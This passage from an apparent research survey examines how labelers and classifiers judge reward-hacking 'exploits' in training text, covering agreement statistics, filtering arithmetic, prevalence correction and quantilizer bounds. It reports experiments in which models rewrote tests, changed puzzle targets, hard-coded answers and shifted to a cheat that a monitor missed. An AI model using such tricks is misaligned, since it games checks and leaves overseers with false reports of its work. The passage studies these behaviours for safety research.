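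Both error and variation were common. For 188 of the 500 pairs, annotators later rejected at least one of their own labels. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa's, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped the labels that annotators had rejected themselves, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that at least two of the annotator's three colleagues accepted. Some of that increase is automatic, because removing labels that colleagues reject leaves labels they agree on. Even so, an average of 1.28 different labels per pair remained. The researchers chose pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so these figures would probably differ for ordinary sentences.

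Individual annotators can also favor one label over another. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the second-round judgments and found that some annotators were consistently stricter than others. By their estimates, a typical annotator accepts about 90% of explanations on a typical pair, while one who is a standard deviation stricter accepts about 76%. This difference resembles the one between the model judges' thresholds, but the estimate is based on only four people.

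The same pattern appears in datasets where people choose between AI responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets in which labelers disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and less than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

This view fits some disputes about exploits better than others. When a faulty test accepts only 3 and 7 as numbers that add up to 10, labelers can reasonably disagree about an agent that adds a line to print those two numbers. A split vote then records that the case is debatable. But if labelers split over the six-line payment test without seeing the colleague's request, they are guessing about a fact, and the missing ticket would settle most of the cases. The votes look the same in both situations, so a developer would need the labelers' reasons to tell the situations apart.

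A unanimous vote is even harder to interpret, because labelers who see only the six lines may all make the same guess. Adding more model judges may not reveal the uncertainty either, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors severely limit how well panels of models capture human disagreement.

### Ordinary pretraining text

No study seems to have measured how far labelers agree about exploits in ordinary pretraining text, such as forum posts and code repositories. The available figures come mostly from agent records and coding exercises in which researchers planted, requested or expected exploits. Exploits are also far more common in these collections than they would be on the web. They appear in more than half of the runs in *BAITBENCH* and about half of the responses in most *RH-Detect* tests.

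The share of exploits in the sample can by itself change kappa a lot. Suppose two labelers each catch 90% of exploits and wrongly flag 5% of legitimate texts, and their errors are independent. If half of the texts are exploits, their kappa is about 0.72. If the same labelers read 10,000 texts of which 100 are exploits, their kappa is about 0.13. They would both flag about 106 texts and disagree on about 960 others.

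A small random sample would not measure agreement well. If 1% of texts are exploits, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten, so changing a few labels could change kappa a great deal. Researchers could add suspicious-looking texts to get more exploits, but the kappa for that sample would not apply to the whole collection.

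## What does filtering on inconsistent labels do to the data and to the model?

When labelers disagree, a developer still has to train one classifier and choose one threshold for it. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 that any well-informed labeler would call exploits, 20,000 doubtful ones on which such labelers would split, and 970,000 that are plainly legitimate. The filter removes 90% of the clear exploits, 20% of the doubtful cases and 5% of the legitimate documents:

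| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear exploits | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Doubtful cases | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Legitimate | 970,000 | 48,500 | 921,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 61,500 | 938,500 |

If only the clear cases count as exploits, the filter's recall is 90% and prevalence falls from 1% to 0.11%. If the doubtful cases count too, recall is 43% and prevalence falls from 3% to 1.8%. For a quantilizer with *q* = 10% that sampled texts in these proportions, the maximum probability of an exploit would fall from 10% to about 1% under the narrow definition and from 30% to 18% under the broad one. Under either definition, 48,500 of the 61,500 documents the developer discards (79%) are plainly legitimate.

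Removing the 4,000 doubtful documents probably achieves very little. Suppose 1,000 of the doubtful documents show the same practice, such as adding a line to satisfy a faulty test. A consistent rule would remove all of these or none. But if labelers split over the practice, the classifier's scores will tend to fall on both sides of the threshold, and small differences in wording will determine which documents are removed. If the filter removes 200 of them, the model still sees 800 examples, and the removal is unlikely to change what it learns.

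Label errors also make a filter less effective against the material it targets. Rathi and Radford measured this in their medical experiments by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random before filtering. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker when the labels were good, but further errors mattered less once the labels were bad. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove far more text, since a large enough model can still learn ordinary material from what remains. But the more aggressive filters also made the models worse at predicting non-medical text.

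They also found a problem that probably matters more for exploits than for medicine. A larger classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels did better than the weak one at labeling single tokens, but worse at labeling whole documents. A word such as "catheter" is medical almost wherever it appears, but no single token in the six-line payment test is exploitative. An exploit filter would therefore have to judge at least whole documents, so it may not be able to overcome errors in the labels it learns from.

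### Which legitimate texts disappear?

The 5% false-positive rate is an average, and errors would not be spread evenly across the documents. Suppose 20,000 of the legitimate documents are test files full of mocks, and the filter removes half of them. The other 38,500 false positives are about 4% of the remaining 950,000 legitimate documents. The overall rate is still 5%, but these test files fall from 2.1% of the legitimate documents to 1.1%.

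Errors like these are likely because the text often lacks the request that would explain a mock, so labelers and classifiers tend to mislabel the same kinds of document.

A model trained on this collection would see ordinary mocks about half as often as before, relative to other legitimate text. It might write them less well, or avoid them in projects such as home-assistant, whose maintainers want agents to mock external services. Rathi and Radford saw a mild version of this when their medical filters slightly lowered the models' scores on biology questions, the subject closest to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. A developer who checked only the average score across many subjects could easily miss such a loss.

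The filter cannot distinguish identical copies of the payment test, so about 30% of those it leaves will still come from exploits. The model cannot distinguish them either. If the file contains nothing else, the model learns how to write this mock, whether the file came from an exploit or an ordinary test. Removing the file would therefore take away a useful example without removing any evidence that people cheat. A file's history affects the model only if some of it is in the training text, for example when a document includes the colleague's request, the six lines and the report that payments work.

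### Countdown-Code

The hypothetical filter leaves 1,000 clear exploits, about one in every thousand remaining documents. Khalifa and colleagues studied the effect of a share about eleven times as large, using an arithmetic puzzle. A model gets a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each number once. It also gets the program that tests its answer, and must submit that program along with the answer. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the puzzle. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one model changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

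The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions as training examples for smaller models. They then applied a common filter, keeping every solution that passed the test as handed in. This removed failed attempts but not successful cheats, which pass the test. About 190 of the 15,599 remaining solutions (about 1.2%) were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find an answer.

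Next, they fine-tuned models by training them further on this small, chosen set of examples, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded any solution that passed the test it came with. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several of the others also began to cheat, but to very different degrees. Cheating rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training, and in a final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

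The models that cheated most also got worse at the puzzle, because they stopped using correct methods they had already learned. The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and in 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzle, according to a model judge. It had cheated on the puzzle by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval it mostly copied expected answers into its programs.

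The cheats remaining in the data clearly caused the model's later cheating, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat before fine-tuning and then ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other countermeasure they tried. Good labels are therefore useful, but these were unusually easy to get because a program can check whether an expression uses four numbers once each and equals 57. The researchers never had to judge anyone's intent.

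### Does a smaller share of exploits help?

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats while keeping the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000. They replaced honest solutions with cheats until the cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set, and then ran reinforcement learning on three small models. The table gives the approximate rate of cheating that each model eventually reached:

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
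|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

All three models took longest to start cheating when only 5% of the examples were cheats, but their final cheating rates did not fall in proportion to the share of cheats. Cutting that share from 20% to 5% more than halved the cheating in Qwen2.5-3B, reduced it slightly in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and only delayed it in Llama-3.2-3B. If exploits in pretraining text behaved like this, a filter that cut their prevalence from 3% to 1.8% could easily make no visible difference after reinforcement learning.

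The share of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on less than 20% of puzzles after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but on about 80% after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. The larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which may explain some of the difference. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on deliberately planted malicious text, where a fixed number of samples was enough regardless of the dataset's size.

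If the share of exploits in the remaining text matters, wrongly removing honest text makes the filter less effective by raising that share. Across the whole invented collection the effect is negligible, since the 48,500 false positives raise the final prevalence of clear exploits only from 0.101% to 0.107%. But the filter removed half of the honest tests with mocks, so any exploits it missed among tests with mocks make up nearly twice the share they would have if it had removed no honest ones.

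These percentages don't carry over directly to pretraining. Every example in the fine-tuning sets was an attempt at the same puzzle, and the later reinforcement learning rewarded the trick that some examples demonstrated. A web collection contains many kinds of exploits scattered among unrelated documents, and most of them would not work on a given task.

### When the same trick is always missed

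The exploits missed by a filter with 90% recall may be spread across many tricks or concentrated in one. Suppose the 10,000 clear exploits consist of ten tricks with 1,000 examples each. If the misses are random, about 100 examples of each trick remain. If the classifier catches every example of nine tricks and none of the tenth, all 1,000 examples of the tenth remain and the others are gone. Recall is 90% in both cases, but in the second the model trains on the full set of examples of a trick that the developer's classifier cannot detect.

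Such a gap is especially harmful if the developer uses the same classifier during reinforcement learning. Suppose an honest solution earns one point, and a cheat earns one point if the classifier misses it and zero if the classifier catches it. If the classifier misses half of all cheats at random, cheating earns half a point on average, so an honest solution earns more whenever the model can find one. But a trick that the classifier always misses earns the full point every time, the same as an honest solution.

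Ward, Hu and colleagues tested this on the same arithmetic puzzle in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the earlier training examples, and the model then cheated on 4.7% of puzzles. In 2.0% of all puzzles it replaced the test with one that always passes, in 1.6% it deleted the check that each number appears once, and in the remaining cheating cases it mostly changed the puzzle. Their monitor, a program that flags cheating during training, detected every replaced test and nothing else.

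Reinforcement learning without the monitor led the model to replace the test in most of its attempts. When Ward and colleagues penalized the attempts the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied only on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

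The same thing happened with a much smaller model that answered simple questions, such as what color a banana is. The scoring gave extra points for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", but the monitor flagged only the first three. When training penalized flagged answers, the model consistently wrote "indeed".

Labelers who share a blind spot could easily produce a classifier like these monitors. If all the labelers consider mocks harmless, the classifier will learn to pass mocks, and no labels will reveal the mistake to the developer. When labelers disagree at random, at least some examples of every trick are labeled as exploits.

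### Honest answers can still teach cheating

Even perfect labels may not be enough if they describe only the finished answer. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass all the tests, even if it needed special cases to do so, and it hacked in 28% of its answers. They then used a model judge to select answers that did not hack and checked the final set by hand.

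Finally, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same type, the model hacked significantly more often than before, and nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on answers that were all hacks. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, hacking decreased.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. In 50% of the honest answers, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass them. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, but decided to write the correct function first and never added one. This program was correctly labeled "honest", but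 the training text also showed a model considering a special case that nobody had suggested.

Another possible explanation is that a model's outputs carry subtle traces of its instructions that only a closely related model can pick up. The effect was strongest when the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on its own answers. But other OpenAI models trained on the same answers also hacked more when the instruction was missing than when it was present, so such traces cannot fully explain the effect. The researchers tested only this type of programming problem and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the same mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

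Reinforcement learning can produce a similar result. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could overwrite the function that scored it. With no countermeasure, it learned to cheat on 79% of the problems. When the researchers used perfectly accurate labels to exclude every cheating attempt from training, the model ended up cheating on 0.9%. However, an attempt counted as cheating only if its solution was wrong. Attempts that solved the problem and also overwrote the function stayed in the training data, and they became more common as training went on.

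If exploits are defined by outcome, none of these examples count, because the programs work. The equivalent in web text might be a forum thread where programmers discuss at length how to fool a test and then post a proper solution. A developer who labels only the code would keep the thread, but one who also labels the discussion would have to decide whether considering a shortcut is exploitative. Labelers would probably agree about that even less than about finished programs.

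### A large filter that sorted by topic

The most relevant experiment on pretraining text concerns how stories, articles and research papers portray the behavior of AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it several thousand situations with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

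Their keyword filter removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", and any that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. The model trained on the unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on the filtered text.

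The researchers trained another model on the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. These documents made up only about 1% of the training text, but the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. Many of the documents described situations from the test questions, which could have made the test too easy. But the result was similar on questions from AI safety textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents. On those questions, the rate was 40% with unfiltered text, 22% with filtering and 6% with the added documents. Combining the filter with the added documents reduced the rate on the original questions to 4%, though most of the extra benefit disappeared after the models were trained further as assistants.

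| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Filtered | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus texts about well-behaved AI | 9% |
| Filtered, plus texts about well-behaved AI | 4% |

An exploit filter may not do the same, because this filter sorted documents by topic, which words like "Skynet" can reveal. In a labeled sample, 230 documents showed AI or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people, and Tice and colleagues wrote their word list to catch all of them while flagging less than 10% of the training text. No list of words could do that for exploits, because the honest and dishonest payment tests contain exactly the same words.

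The filter also removed texts about well-behaved AI, because it flagged most discussion of AI. The 14-point drop is therefore not due only to removing texts about misconduct. A comparable exploit filter would delete nearly every document that mentions software tests. Models trained on the remaining text might well cheat on tests less often, but they would also learn much less about testing.

Even when sorting by topic, the filter wrongly removed many texts, which the researchers accepted so that it would miss as little as possible. It removed a news report about a public meeting on military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. It presumably also removed texts about electrical equipment, because the list included "transformer", the name of the design behind most language models. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. After training as assistants,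 the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. The filtered model did worse on questions about the AI's own personality, scoring closer to chance, probably because it had read so little about how an AI assistant behaves.

Developers of current models still filter mostly by topic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

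Adding good examples has a practical advantage over removing bad ones, because a developer knows what the added documents contain and doesn't need to label the rest of the collection. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. These resemble the honest answers that taught GPT-4o-mini to hack, yet they had the opposite effect. One difference is that the documents explain why the AI rejected the action, while GPT-4o-mini often mentioned a special case and then simply didn't write it. If that is the reason, a label for reasoning would have to record how a text treats a shortcut, not only whether it mentions one.

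### Can removing bad examples make a model harder to correct?

A kind of misconduct may be harder to train out of a model that has never seen examples of it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with toxic language. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from the abusive forum 4chan to make up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model writes.

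The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, as rated by an automatic tool on one of their two sets of prompts:

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

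Before correction, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. After every type of correction, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model, although fine-tuning made only a small difference. Strong steering noticeably damaged both models' ability to predict ordinary text. Weak steering did little harm, and it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again at higher shares.

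Li and colleagues explain this by how the models represent toxicity. If a model was trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated ideas, so correcting for toxicity also disturbs those ideas. Training on more toxic text makes the representation more distinct, which allows a more precise correction. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did detect toxicity somewhat better in the model trained with the most 4chan text.

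The medical experiments seem to contradict this, because one form of token filtering doubled the rate at which models learned to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse a missing subject by noticing unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences use familiar words, so a model must have learned what makes them toxic to recognize them. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. When the filter removed whole documents instead of tokens, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

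In this respect exploits are probably more like toxicity than medicine. The command that deletes a failing test also deletes an obsolete one, and a stored answer looks much like a useful table of prime numbers. A developer who wants a model to accept the legitimate use and reject the exploit may need to show it both. A filter that removes most of the clear exploits and an arbitrary fifth of the doubtful cases leaves the model fewer contrasts to learn from. None of these studies tested this for exploits, and the best share of bad examples could be very different from 10%.

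Results from Tice and colleagues somewhat support the idea. They trained another model with added documents about misaligned AI, which raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After further training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model's rate was 21%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model and 28% for the filtered one. Timing apparently mattered, because the rate after the same assistant training was 42% when the researchers added such documents only during roughly the last tenth of pretraining. They had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

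## What does a measured frequency of exploits mean when the definition is unsettled?

The filter flagged 61,500 of the million documents in the invented collection, or 6.15%. This differs from the share of exploits because the 61,500 include many legitimate documents and leave out the exploits that the classifier missed. A developer can correct for these errors by checking a sample of the classifier's decisions. But the collection also contains 20,000 doubtful documents, and checking can't show whether they should count as exploits while the definition is unsettled.

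Sampling error is a separate and simpler problem. Suppose 1% of the documents are exploits under an agreed definition, and people who never make mistakes read 1,000 random documents. They will usually find between about 4 and 17 exploits, which gives an estimate between 0.4% and 1.7%. If they read 100,000, the estimate will usually be within 0.07 percentage points of the truth.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

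The documents that a classifier flags are the exploits it catches plus the legitimate documents it flags by mistake. If *p* is the prevalence, then

flagged share = recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease.

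To apply it to the collection, the developer needs auditors to label a sample of documents, which gives the classifier's recall and false-positive rate. Those rates depend on the definition the auditors use:

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an exploit | Clear cases only | Clear and doubtful cases |
| Recall | 90% | 43.3% |
| False-positive rate | 5.3% | 5% |
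| Correction | (6.15 − 5.3) / (90 − 5.3) | (6.15 − 5) / (43.3 − 5) |
| Prevalence | 1% | 3% |

The false-positive rate is slightly higher under the narrow definition because the 4,000 doubtful documents that the classifier flagged now count as mistakes.

Both answers are correct, since the collection contains 10,000 clear exploits and 30,000 clear or doubtful ones. You can't use the formula to choose between them, because the auditors apply a definition when they label the texts, before the calculation begins. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade answers. They treat human labels as the truth and assume that people either don't disagree or have resolved their disagreements by a protocol set in advance.

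The correction is still worth making. Under the narrow definition, the uncorrected 6.15% is about six times too high. Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected share is too high when what is being counted is rare and too low when it is common. With the narrow definition's error rates, an uncorrected share would be right only if about 35% of the documents were exploits.

They also give a formula for the uncertainty from the audit. If auditors label 10,000 random documents, the estimates are roughly 1% ± 0.5 points under the narrow definition and 3% ± 1.2 points under the broad one. These ranges don't overlap, and a larger audit would separate them further.

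The broad estimate is less certain mainly because the formula divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.38 instead of 0.85. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this difference to measure a judge's quality and finds that corrected estimates become unreliable as it shrinks. The same classifier, run on the same documents, therefore gives a less reliable estimate under the broad definition.

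When exploits are rare, small errors in the false-positive rate change the estimate a lot. If the auditors had measured that rate as 6% instead of 5.3%, the narrow estimate would have been about 0.2%, and at 6.5% it would have been negative. Auditors who have correctly labeled 10,000 random documents would do better to ignore the classifier and count the exploits they found, which gives 1% ± 0.2 points.

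The correction is more useful when someone has already measured the classifier's error rates on other data, but those rates must also hold in the sample being counted. *Pitfalls in Quantification Assessment*, by Hassan, Maletzke and Batista, notes that the correction would be perfect if the sample's own error rates were known, but that it is often far from perfect when the rates are estimated on other data.

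Suppose a second collection has 0.5% clear exploits but many more test files full of mocks, which raise the false-positive rate to 8%. The classifier flags 8.4% of it. With the first collection's error rates, the formula gives a prevalence of 3.7%, almost four times that of the first collection, although the second collection's actual rate of clear exploits is half as high.

Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. A model judge grading two models' answers to biology questions could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for one model but did noticeably better for the other. When Fiedler corrected both scores with error rates measured on only one model, the more accurate model appeared clearly less accurate. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model before comparing the models.

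The correction also can't measure how many exploits a filter misses. At the same threshold, the classifier flags none of the remaining 938,500 documents, including any exploits, so people have to audit a sample of them.

### A separate limit for each definition

The quantilizer bound turns prevalence into a limit on behavior, by dividing it by *q*. If a quantilizer with *q* = 10% sampled texts in the proportions of the collection, its limits would be:

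| What counts as an exploit | Limit before filtering | Limit after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 10% | 1.1% |
| Doubtful cases | 20% | 17% |
| Both | 30% | 18% |

The theorem holds for any set of actions, so it doesn't depend on how exploits are defined. Its proof adds up the probabilities of the actions in the set and never uses the fact that they are exploits. After filtering, at most 1.1% of the quantilizer's actions can be clear exploits and at most 18% can be clear or doubtful ones, and people who disagree about the definition can accept both bounds.

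The developer can no longer put a single number in a safety claim. The theorem supports the claim "This system takes an exploit at most 1.1% of the time" if doubtful cases don't count as exploits, but if they do, the rate could be sixteen times that limit.

The definition also determines how strongly the developer may optimize. Suppose a company sets a limit of 5%. After filtering, the narrow definition would allow *q* to be as low as 2.1%, so the quantilizer could choose from roughly the best fiftieth of the base distribution. The broad definition would require a *q* of at least 36%, which is much closer to plain imitation, even though the base distribution is the same.

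### Weighting exploits by harm

A developer could reply that nobody needs to count exploits, because only the damage they do matters. Taylor's bound on expected harm supports this, because it requires someone to say how harmful each action is, but not which actions are exploits.

Suppose a clear exploit does one unit of harm, a legitimate document does none, and a doubtful case does *w* units. The average harm per document before filtering is 0.01 + 0.02*w*, and with *q* = 10% the quantilizer's limit is 10 times that:

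| Harm of a doubtful case (*w*) | Limit before filtering | Limit after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The top and bottom rows are the narrow and broad definitions, so weighting moves the dispute into the choice of *w*. Carey assumes that the human demonstrations have an average hidden loss of at most *k*, which limits the quantilizer's hidden loss to at most *k*/*q*. People who disagree about *w* will also disagree about *k*.

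But that disagreement may be easier to tolerate. Labelers might well agree that adding a line for a faulty test that accepts only 3 and 7 does little harm, even if they can't agree on whether it is an exploit. If they all put *w* between 0 and 0.1, the limit before filtering would be between 0.10 and 0.12, which is close enough for most purposes. After filtering, the same range of weights gives limits that differ by a factor of 2.6, because the filter has left 16 doubtful documents for every clear exploit.

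Weighting also has difficulties that counting avoids. The harm from the faked payment test depends on what happens next. The shop loses an hour if somebody tries a real payment before it opens, but it could lose days of sales if nobody does. The text would rarely show which happened.

Rare, serious cases can also dominate the average. Ten documents with 1,000 units of harm each would add as much harm as all 10,000 clear exploits, and a random audit of 10,000 documents would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten. Harm weighting therefore seems most useful when the doubtful cases are clearly minor and the worst cases are not far worse than the typical one.

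### From documents to tasks

Even with an agreed definition, the share of exploits in a collection does not measure the chance that a model will exploit a particular task. A model's output depends on its prompt, and exploits are more common in some situations than in others.

Suppose 20,000 of the million documents are about tests that are faulty or nearly impossible to pass, and these include half of the 10,000 clear exploits. Exploits then make up 25% of those documents and about 0.5% of the rest. A model that imitated the collection perfectly would exploit about a quarter of such tasks, even though only 1% of its training text shows exploits. A quantilizer working on one of these tasks chooses among the model's possible outputs for that task, so the relevant *p* is 25%. With *q* = 10%, the bound is 250%, which guarantees nothing. The 10% limit in the earlier table applies only to text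 drawn from the whole collection.

*BAITBENCH*, which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, shows how much the measured rate of exploits can depend on the task. Prasad and colleagues report that 57.1% of all the judges' verdicts were reward hacking. The rate was 70.7% when the dataset had 100 rows, 52.7% at 10,000 rows and 47.9% at 100,000. The agents' training text was the same throughout, so the share of exploits in that text could not equal all of these rates. Half of the runs used a prompt that told agents not to rely on strategies that would fail to generalize, which lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

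The 57.1% also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. In the coin-flip task, where there was nothing to learn, the average rate was 16.3%. A benchmark with more tasks like this one would have produced a lower overall rate for the same agents.

The denominator can also be unclear. Gabor and colleagues tried to compare their results with Anthropic's, which included a 5% failure rate on held-out tests for Claude Sonnet 4. They could not tell whether this was a percentage of all tasks or only of those where the model had passed the visible tests. If a model passes the visible tests on 100 of 200 tasks and fails the held-out tests on 10 of those 100, its failure rate is 5% of all tasks but 10% of the tasks where it passed the visible tests.

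The frequency of exploits in a training collection is similarly ambiguous, because developers can count documents or tokens. If exploits make up 1% of documents but each is ten times as long as an ordinary document, as agent trajectories might be, they make up about 9% of the tokens.

### When a third of the bugs were not bugs

Software researchers have had a similar problem with the word "bug". Projects keep databases of reported problems and requests, each labeled with a category such as "bug" or "feature request". For years, researchers used the reports labeled "bug" to identify the faulty parts of a program and predict where more faults would appear.

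Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked those categories by hand for 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects. They wrote rules for each category, and one researcher classified every report using the discussion and, where necessary, the code change. A second independently reclassified the 3,093 reports that the first had judged to be in the wrong category. The two researchers disagreed on 340 of these and settled them together. The work took 725 hours, at about four minutes per inspection.

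The researchers found that 33.8% of the reports marked "bug" were really something else, such as requests for improvements or corrections to documentation. Across all categories, 42.6% of reports were misclassified. These figures could be too low, since nobody rechecked the reports whose category the first researcher had accepted.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that the main cause is that users and developers see problems differently. Users tend to call any problem a bug, while developers know what the program was supposed to do. The person filing a report chooses its category, often by leaving the default, which is "bug" in many systems. Developers rarely correct the category after fixing the problem.

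The errors had large effects on measurements based on the reports. On average, 39% of the source files marked as buggy had never had a bug, and the share ranged from 21% to 70% across the projects. Between 16% and 40% of the files originally ranked in the top 10% by number of bugs dropped out of that group after the reclassification. The errors mostly inflated the number of bugs, so they did not cancel out. In four of the five projects, at most 1% of the files with no reported bug turned out to have one.

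More than 150 published studies had cited the two standard methods for linking bug reports to code. Herzig and colleagues warned that any that hadn't checked their data could be biased, and named several of their own papers as examples. They did not redo the earlier studies, so it is unclear how many conclusions would have changed. They also thought cleaner data might improve some of the prediction methods.

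But the figure of one third also depends on a definition. One report marked "bug" was about a program that could use too much memory when it fetched large amounts of data from an Oracle database. The developers wrote a method that used less memory, and Herzig and colleagues reclassified the report as an improvement because the program had no defect. Someone whose server had run out of memory might still call it a bug. The researchers acknowledge that no clear definition separates features from improvements, and that different rules would certainly have changed their results.

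They dealt with this by publishing the complete rules and the relabeled data, so anyone who disagrees with a rule can apply another and recount. Labelers of training text would find this harder, because they often don't have the discussion that explains a piece of code. Auditing 10,000 documents at four minutes each would take about 670 hours, even if the documents contained everything the auditors needed.

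### How to report a frequency

A measured frequency of exploits needs a stated definition, preferably one that the researchers chose before they saw the results. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines hacking as certain acts, such as hard-coding answers that an agent read from a file, and excludes heuristic solutions that show no sign of having been built around the tests. One reason it gives is that researchers can commit to such a definition in advance, whereas with a definition based on outcomes, the results would depend on how they checked whether the work was correct.

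The report should also describe what evidence the labelers had. In the same study, a model judge reads the problem and the agent's final code but not the record of the agent's actions. A separate mechanical check uses other evidence. The two can disagree about a run, so a rate based on the judge would mean something slightly different from a rate based on the check.

A single definition can still hide how much depends on it, so a developer should give the frequency under more than one. For the invented collection, an honest report might look like this:

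| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Clear exploits | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Doubtful cases | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Clear and doubtful together | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The middle row shows that the filter removed almost none of the doubtful cases, which is not obvious from either total. Presenting the range from 1% to 3% as a margin of error would mislead readers into thinking that the truth is probably near 2%, which is wrong under both definitions. Each percentage needs its own margin of error for sampling and for the classifier's mistakes.

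Showing the doubtful share also exposes a cutoff that researchers often set without mentioning it. To estimate how common something is, they usually count an item if at least a certain share of raters would choose that label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, a study of ratings where more than one answer is reasonable, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that this cutoff is a policy decision. Suppose 40% of labelers would call each of the 20,000 doubtful documents an exploit. The prevalence is then 1% with a cutoff of 50% and 3% with a cutoff of 30%.

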